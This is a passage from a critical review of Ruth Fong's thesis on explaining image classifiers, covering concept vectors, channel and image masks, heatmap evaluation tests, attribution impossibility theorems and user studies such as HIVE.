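Every concept in a layer gets a vector with the same number of dimensions, so one can compare concepts by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. In segmentation, the nearest concepts to "dog" are "cat" (0.81) and "horse" (0.73). In classification, they are "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65). Fong and Vedaldi conclude that segmentation captures relationships between similar objects, while classification captures those between an object and its parts. This makes sense, but the choice of training images may explain much of the difference. A segmentation vector rarely has to separate dogs from cats, so the vectors for "dog" and "cat" can be very similar. A classification vector only has to detect whether a dog is in the picture, and a muzzle is good evidence of that.

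Fong and Vedaldi also add and subtract concept vectors, as researchers had done with word vectors. The vector nearest to "grass" + "blue" − "green" is "sky." In the introduction to the thesis, Fong cites this as a sign that CNNs have a coherent understanding of concepts.

The cosine, however, is only 0.17, an angle of about 80 degrees, compared with 90 for unrelated directions. This best match is no closer than we would expect by chance. If the 682 concept vectors were random directions in a 256-dimensional space, their cosines with any given vector would typically be around 0.06 in size, and the largest would usually be about 0.19.

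"Sky" ranked first among all the concepts, which counts in favor of the result because chance would rarely produce that in a single attempt. The runners-up were "patio" and "greenhouse," at 0.10. But Fong and Vedaldi show only four such sums and don't report how many they tried or how often the expected concept ranked first. The vectors may have some structure of this kind, but one good example is weak evidence that a network has learned how concepts combine.

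### Which channels a decision needs

Everything so far concerns what the channels encode. In the 2019 paper, Fong and colleagues asked which channels a particular decision needs. They took GoogLeNet, stopped at a layer with 528 channels, and multiplied each channel by its own mask value. They then fed the result through the rest of the network. With A(x) for the activations of image x at that layer and g for the remaining layers, the search is for

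mₐ = the mask m that maximizes g(m ⊗ A(x)), among masks that keep a channels.

The program uses the same kind of size constraint as the image masks and tries 21 sizes, from 1 channel to all 528. It then selects the smallest size at which the class score is at least as high as with the intact network. For a photograph of a Leonberg, a large breed of dog, 25 channels were enough. It took 10 channels for an image of an Ibizan hound and 35 for one of a bighorn sheep.

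A list of 25 channel numbers is hard to interpret, so Fong and colleagues generate one image whose activations line up with the masked activations and another whose activations line up with the unmasked ones. Comparing the two images suggests what the selected channels respond to.

Averaging the masks over all the validation images of a class shows which channels the network relies on most often for that class. For chickadees it was channel 466, and for African elephants channel 124. In both cases the generated pictures look quite specific to the class, though Fong and colleagues show only these two examples. In one version of the abstract, they also report that the network tends to be more accurate on classes where it consistently relies on the same channel across images, but the thesis leaves this finding out.

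The Leonberg result shows that these 25 channels are sufficient, but not that the network ignores the other 503. A different set of 25 might have worked as well. Some of the silenced channels may also have counted against "Leonberg," in which case removing them would have raised the score. The channel search also lacks a safeguard that Fong and colleagues use when they edit images, where they require smooth masks to keep the search from finding strange patterns that fool the network. Smoothness can't be required of channels because they have no natural order. A layer with 503 channels set to zero is probably as unusual for the network as a badly blurred photograph.

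### Decoded or used?

Channel masks are one link between the thesis's two lines of work. In her discussion chapter, Fong suggests another, which is to view Net2Vec itself as learning a weighted perturbation of the channels.

Both methods multiply each channel by a learned number. The channel mask method then runs the result through the network's later layers and measures the network's class score, while Net2Vec passes it to a small new classifier that Fong and Vedaldi trained on human labels. Deleting every layer after conv5 would not change Net2Vec's concept vectors, so Net2Vec is not a perturbation in the sense that the image-editing papers use.

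The difference matters because a layer can contain information that the network never uses. For example, a layer might have two channels, one for dogs and one for grass, with the "Leonberg" score depending only on the dog channel. Net2Vec would find an excellent vector for grass, with all its weight on the grass channel, but setting that channel to zero would not change the score. Net2Vec shows that one can decode a concept from the activations, but not whether the network uses it.

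Experiments that switch off channels can address that question, and Fong reviews two from 2018. Morcos and colleagues found that a channel's selectivity for one class did not predict well how much overall accuracy fell when the channel was switched off. Zhou and colleagues replied that switching off a selective channel does reduce accuracy for the class it favors. Both can be true, because a drop in one class out of a thousand barely changes the average. Zhou's result is some evidence that networks often use selective channels, but it concerns only the classes the network was trained to name. A concept like "grass" or "blue" could still be easy to decode without affecting the network's answer.

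Two other groups independently developed concept vectors at about the same time and tied them to the network's output from the start. Kim and colleagues' method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), estimates how much a concept matters to a class, for example whether stripes matter more than dots for "zebra." It does this by checking whether a small step in the concept's direction would raise the class score. Interpretable basis decomposition, by Zhou and colleagues, splits a single prediction into concepts and gives each a percentage. Both methods do more to explain decisions than Net2Vec, which examines in more depth how many channels it takes to represent a concept and how concepts relate to one another.

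The thesis's own methods could be used to test whether the channels that encode a concept also affect the network's decisions. One could silence the channels with the largest Net2Vec weights for "dog" and see whether the scores for dog breeds fall more than when the same number of other channels are silenced. One could also check whether the 25 channels that sustain "Leonberg" have large Net2Vec weights for "dog." Neither the 2018 paper nor the 2019 paper reports such a test.

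## What the thesis says an explanation after training can establish

Fong wants an explanation to be faithful and as informative as possible about some aspect of the model's behavior. An explanation can be easy to understand without being either. A heatmap that outlines a dog is easy to read whether or not the network relied on the dog. A printout of all of AlexNet's weights is perfectly accurate, but a reader would learn almost nothing from it.

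To ensure faithfulness, Fong recommends methods whose explanations are falsifiable. Anyone can test a deletion mask by blurring the region it marks and checking whether the class score drops sharply. Many other heatmaps are made by passing a signal backward through the network's layers, and Fong asks what it means when one of them highlights a region. If that meaning is unclear, no test can show that the heatmap is wrong.

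A clear meaning isn't enough either. The gradient has one, yet for a linear classifier it explains nothing about a particular image.

Fong draws the contrast between masks and other heatmaps a little too sharply. Any heatmap becomes falsifiable once someone attaches a prediction to it. Fong and Vedaldi did this with contrastive excitation backprop when they blurred the truck bumper it had highlighted and saw the truck's score rise. Masks have the advantage of already including a prediction, though the claim that no smaller mask would do remains hard to check. A falsifiable explanation may still be false, so a mask should be called "faithful" only if it passes such tests.

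Other researchers were making the same demand. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that the field relies too heavily on intuition about individual examples, which has sometimes produced illusory progress. Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, are still trying to address the lack of methods for falsifying explanations.

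### Arms and dumbbells

Fong's best argument about evaluation uses an example from a 2015 article by Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues, in which a network has learned to recognize dumbbells by the arms holding them. The shortcut works well because arms appear in most photographs of dumbbells. A perfectly faithful heatmap for "dumbbell" would highlight the arms, but the pointing game would count that as a miss because the brightest point is not on a dumbbell. A worse method that always finds the main object would score a hit and hide a flaw that the developer needs to know about.

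Fong concludes that finding the object is a useful task but an insufficient measure of an explanation. That seems right, and it applies to her own papers, which also report pointing-game scores. Those scores still have some value, because if a network relies on the object, a method that keeps missing it is probably a bad one. But interpreting the scores requires knowing what the network relies on, which is what the heatmap was supposed to show.

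### Deletion scores

A deletion score avoids this circularity by testing the heatmap against the network instead of against a human outline. A program removes regions of the image in the order the heatmap ranks them and records how far the network's performance falls at each step. If a class score starts at 0.9 and drops to 0.2 after the first removal, the heatmap ranked an important region first, whereas a drop to only 0.8 means it probably didn't. Fong calls this test the "deletion game," a name she also gives to one of her searches for a mask. An insertion score reverses the process by adding regions back to an empty or blurred image.

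Fong says that this measure properly accounts for faithfulness, but she has two reservations. First, it favors speckled heatmaps, because a hundred scattered pixels can disrupt a whole dog, while a solid block of the same size covers only an ear. The scattered holes also look unnatural, which alone may confuse the classifier. Second, the measure favors methods that work the way the test does, such as XRAI, which builds its heatmap by greedily adding image segments one at a time. This second reservation also applies to her own masks, since her program finds them by editing the image and tracking the score.

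To address this, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the classifier on the edited images so that they no longer differ from its training data. But the retrained classifier is a different network. Its accuracy shows how much information the remaining pixels carry, which may differ from what the original network used.

Researchers still rely on these scores. *ConEx* (2026), which introduces a new heatmap method, uses insertion and deletion to measure faithfulness. On bird photographs, the new method's deletion score for one network is 8.19, compared with 9.21 for the next best method and 12.63 for Grad-CAM (lower is better). Given the biases Fong describes, a one-point lead is weak evidence that a method is more faithful.

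### Sanity checks

Fong puts more weight on four simple tests that a heatmap method should pass. In the first, Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues add the same constant to every pixel in a way that leaves the network's predictions unchanged, and the heatmap should not change either.

The toy classifier f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ shows how a sensible method can fail. For the picture (5, 0), taking the derivative with respect to the mask gives the explanation (15, 0). Brightening both pixels by 1 and subtracting 4 from the classifier's output to compensate leaves the output at 15 but changes the explanation to (18, 1), so the originally black pixel now gets some of the credit. This happens because the method treats zero as "missing," and after the shift zero no longer stands for black. A mask based on blur would keep the explanation the same, because blurring a uniformly brighter picture gives a uniformly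 brighter blur.

Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed two more tests. One replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, and the other trains a network on randomly shuffled labels. Both changes should alter the heatmap. If the heatmap stays the same, the method cannot be showing what the network learned.

The fourth test, which is partly Fong's own, checks whether a heatmap depends on the class it is meant to explain. It comes from *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020), which she includes as an appendix. The thesis describes the test as randomly permuting the class, but the paper compares the heatmaps for the classes that the network ranks most and least likely, for each of 1,000 ImageNet images. In one example these are a Cardigan Welsh corgi and a black widow spider. The picture contains no spider, so the spider map should be uninformative, and the correlation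 between the two maps should be near zero.

For two popular methods, excitation backprop and guided backprop, the correlation was close to 1 at every layer tested, so they produced nearly the same map for the corgi as for the spider. This is a serious defect in a method meant to explain why the network chose one class over another. Contrastive excitation backprop had the correlation closest to zero.

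Grad-CAM and some other methods had negative correlations, which Rebuffi and colleagues attribute to the network having learned that evidence for one class counts against the other. If they are right, a faithful map should show this relationship, and zero may not be the ideal score.

They also propose meta-saliency, a way to improve the scores. Before computing the map, they let the network take one small training step toward the class in question. This brings the correlation between the two maps closer to zero for nearly every method. But the map then describes a slightly altered network, and the alteration directly helps the method do well on the test, so a better score is less reassuring.

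The paper is more convincing when it explains why Grad-CAM works only at the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions to get one weight per channel, then adds up the weighted channels. In earlier layers, many channels respond to both dogs and cats. Because each channel has the same weight at every position, the method can't separate the two animals. At most of ResNet50's earlier layers, Grad-CAM did worse in the pointing game than always choosing the center of the image.

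Fong compares the four checks to unit tests, the small automatic tests that programmers use to catch bugs. Failing one exposes a defect, but passing all four doesn't show that a heatmap is good. For example, a program could draw random static, using the network's class probabilities and the name of the chosen class as its starting number. The static would change with the weights, the training labels and the class, and stay the same under a harmless shift of the pixels, so it would pass all four tests without explaining anything. Among real methods, contrastive excitation backprop did best on class sensitivity but highlighted the wrong part of the truck.

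### Impossibility results

Since 2020, researchers have proved that some kinds of attribution cannot do what people use them for. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods with two properties that many had considered desirable. A method is "complete" if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for some baseline, such as a black image. It is "linear" if, whenever a model adds up separate contributions from its features, the method gives each feature the score it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used methods, have both.

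In a model with a single feature and a baseline of 0, completeness means that the attribution must equal f(x) − f(0). If both outputs are 4, the attribution is zero, whether the output near x is rising steeply, falling steeply or flat. Someone who reads zero as "this feature doesn't matter" may therefore be wrong.

The general theorem extends this to models with many features. Bilodeau and colleagues consider any two ways a model might behave near an example, such as rising or falling as a feature increases. They show that either behavior can be kept fixed near the example while the model is changed far away to give the attribution any value. A user who sees only the attribution therefore can't reliably tell which behavior the model has. The guaranteed rates of correct answers for the two behaviors add up to at most 1, which is no better than flipping a coin. The theorem requires a flexible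 family of models, and neural networks are flexible enough.

It is also a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable for networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each dataset and comparing the attributions with what happened when they changed a feature slightly. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing. On simple tables of data, the plain gradient and other local methods could do better. On images, every method they tried was about as good as guessing, but they changed one pixel at a time, so the result is only loosely relevant to heatmaps that mark whole regions.

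Fong's masks fall outside the theorem because their values don't have to add up to any particular total. The paper recommends settling on the exact question first and then running the model many times on changed inputs to answer it, which is roughly what blurring the spoon and the jar did. This advice supports her preference for edits over signals passed backward through the network, but it doesn't show that blur is the right edit, or that a result for one photograph carries over to the next.

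*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking includes every feature, not that its scores add up to the output. Two equally accurate models can rely on different members of a correlated pair, so a ranking that stays the same for both must be wrong about one of the models. The core proof takes four lines, and the proof checker Lean has verified it.

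The theorem is less of a problem for Fong than it sounds, because she explains one particular trained network and can therefore give up stability. If one network detects dumbbells by the arms and another by the weights, their masks should differ. The theorem matters more to anyone who hopes to use a heatmap to learn what dumbbell classifiers in general rely on.

### Measuring concepts, and who sets the measures

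Heatmaps had several competing tests, but Fong reports little agreement on how to judge concept vectors and other methods that examine the inside of the network. Most papers used their own measures or showed a few attractive examples. Net2Vec fits that description fairly well, with its own comparisons and its example of "grass" plus "blue" minus "green." The abstract of a 2026 CVPR tutorial, *Principled Interpretability in Vision Models*, still describes interpretability research as fragmented and without standardized evaluation.

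Net2Vec is also limited to concepts that a weighted sum of channels can detect, whichever measure is used. Suppose a concept is present when exactly one of two channels is active, and absent otherwise. Weights large enough to detect either channel alone would give an even higher sum when both are active, so no concept vector could represent the concept. When Net2Vec fails to find a concept, the layer may still encode it in another form.

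In a later talk, *Directions in Interpretability* (2023), Fong presented a study with Vikram Ramaswamy, Sunnie Kim and Olga Russakovsky that applied Network Dissection to one scene classifier using two different collections of labeled images. Network Dissection labeled the same 123 channels with both collections, but for 69 of them the two labels named very different concepts. The concept vectors that TCAV produced from the two collections also had low cosine similarity. Net2Vec learned its vectors from BRODEN alone, so its results may also depend on that choice of dataset.

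The same study found that explanations often use concepts that are harder to learn than the class they explain. If "bed" is harder to detect in the network's activations than "bedroom," the network probably doesn't recognize bedrooms by first recognizing beds. Fong takes this as a sign that such explanations are not causal. The inference is reasonable, but the study measured difficulty with a linear classifier, which has the same limitation as Net2Vec.

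Fong also worries about who designs the tests, because the research community has close ties to companies that profit from AI. She expects these ties to weaken the community's scrutiny of its own models, and she recommends bringing more kinds of people into the discussion and setting up audits. She has such a tie herself, since she developed TorchRay, a software package of attribution methods and benchmarks, with Facebook. TorchRay's code is public, so outsiders can check it more easily.

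Better measures won't help much if the party giving the explanation would rather hide the truth. *Explainable AI works, but only when we don't need it* (2023), a blog post about a research talk, gives the example of a company that has refused someone a loan. The company has little reason to reveal what drove the decision, because applicants could then change just enough to get a different answer. The falsifiability of Fong's explanations helps here only if the applicant or an auditor can run the model.

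### Trained networks or interpretable ones

Fong concedes that designing an interpretable model is arguably easier than interpreting one afterward. She explains the popularity of post hoc work mostly by researchers' habit of building the most accurate model they can before turning to interpretability. She adds that most models designed to be interpretable were outside deep learning and tended not to match its abilities.

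In a footnote, Fong refers readers to Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Rudin reasons that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere, it could replace the model. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate.

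Fong doesn't answer Rudin directly, but her framework suggests a partial reply. A claim based on a mask covers one image and one kind of edit, and it can be entirely true without reproducing the network. A scientist who wants to know how AlexNet works has to study AlexNet. But a hospital needs to know how a system will behave with new patients, and true statements about past images don't settle that. For the hospital, Rudin has the better case, provided that a good enough interpretable model exists.

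That condition may be easier to meet than it was in 2020. In Chicago Booth's *Can we break open AI's black box?*, the researcher Bryon Aragam says that even the deepest network imaginable can be built to be interpretable from the beginning. Some researchers also convert trained networks into models that use named concepts to make decisions. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) presents one such method and asks volunteers whether its explanations faithfully describe the image. This repeats the dumbbell mistake, because an explanation can describe the image accurately without describing the model accurately. The study also showed volunteers only images that the models had classified correctly, so it can't show whether the explanations would help people catch errors.

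Fong has worked both on explaining models after training and on designing interpretable ones. She helped design an interpretable model during her doctorate, and her page at Princeton University, where she joined the teaching faculty in 2021, lists both kinds of research. The page also lists UFO, a 2023 method that addresses the tension between understandability and faithfulness, which the thesis had only described. UFO gives each a separate mathematical objective so that a user can control both.

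### Can people use the explanations?

The largest change in Fong's later views is that she wants researchers to test explanations on people. *HIVE* (2021), which she wrote with Kim, Russakovsky and two others, reports studies with nearly 1,000 participants. The studies cover Grad-CAM and three models designed to be interpretable: BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. The last two justify an answer with similar-looking patches from training images.

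In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. More than half were fairly or somewhat confident even when the prediction was wrong. In another, they saw explanations for several possible classes and had to choose the right one. When the model had made a mistake, they chose correctly about 25% of the time, no better than guessing.

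These results count against both camps. Building the explanation into the model didn't help people spot its errors, so Rudin's remedy isn't enough on its own. The explanations may still have been faithful, because a network can make a mistake for reasons that look sensible, and a faithful account of those reasons would also persuade people that the prediction was right. HIVE also didn't test Fong's perturbation masks.

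*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asks people for finer ratings than they can reliably give. Its second objection is that HIVE hides the similarity values that prototype models use and sorts the patches by class, which the models don't do. These objections weaken the findings on ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, but the second doesn't apply to the result for Grad-CAM.

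Fong and her colleagues then interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and sound. Some found heatmaps intuitive and thought they would help spot mistakes. Others found them confusing, and one wondered whether the colors had to do with the weather. Users also complained that a heatmap doesn't show why a region matters. In her 2023 talk, Fong concludes that explanations should address "why" as well as "what," and that researchers should design them with the people who will use them.

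HIVE also asked how accurate a model without explanations would have to be for participants to choose it over one with explanations. Participants tended to prefer explanations to extra accuracy, especially in high-risk settings such as veterinary medicine. This is uncomfortable because the explanations in these studies had barely helped them notice the model's errors.
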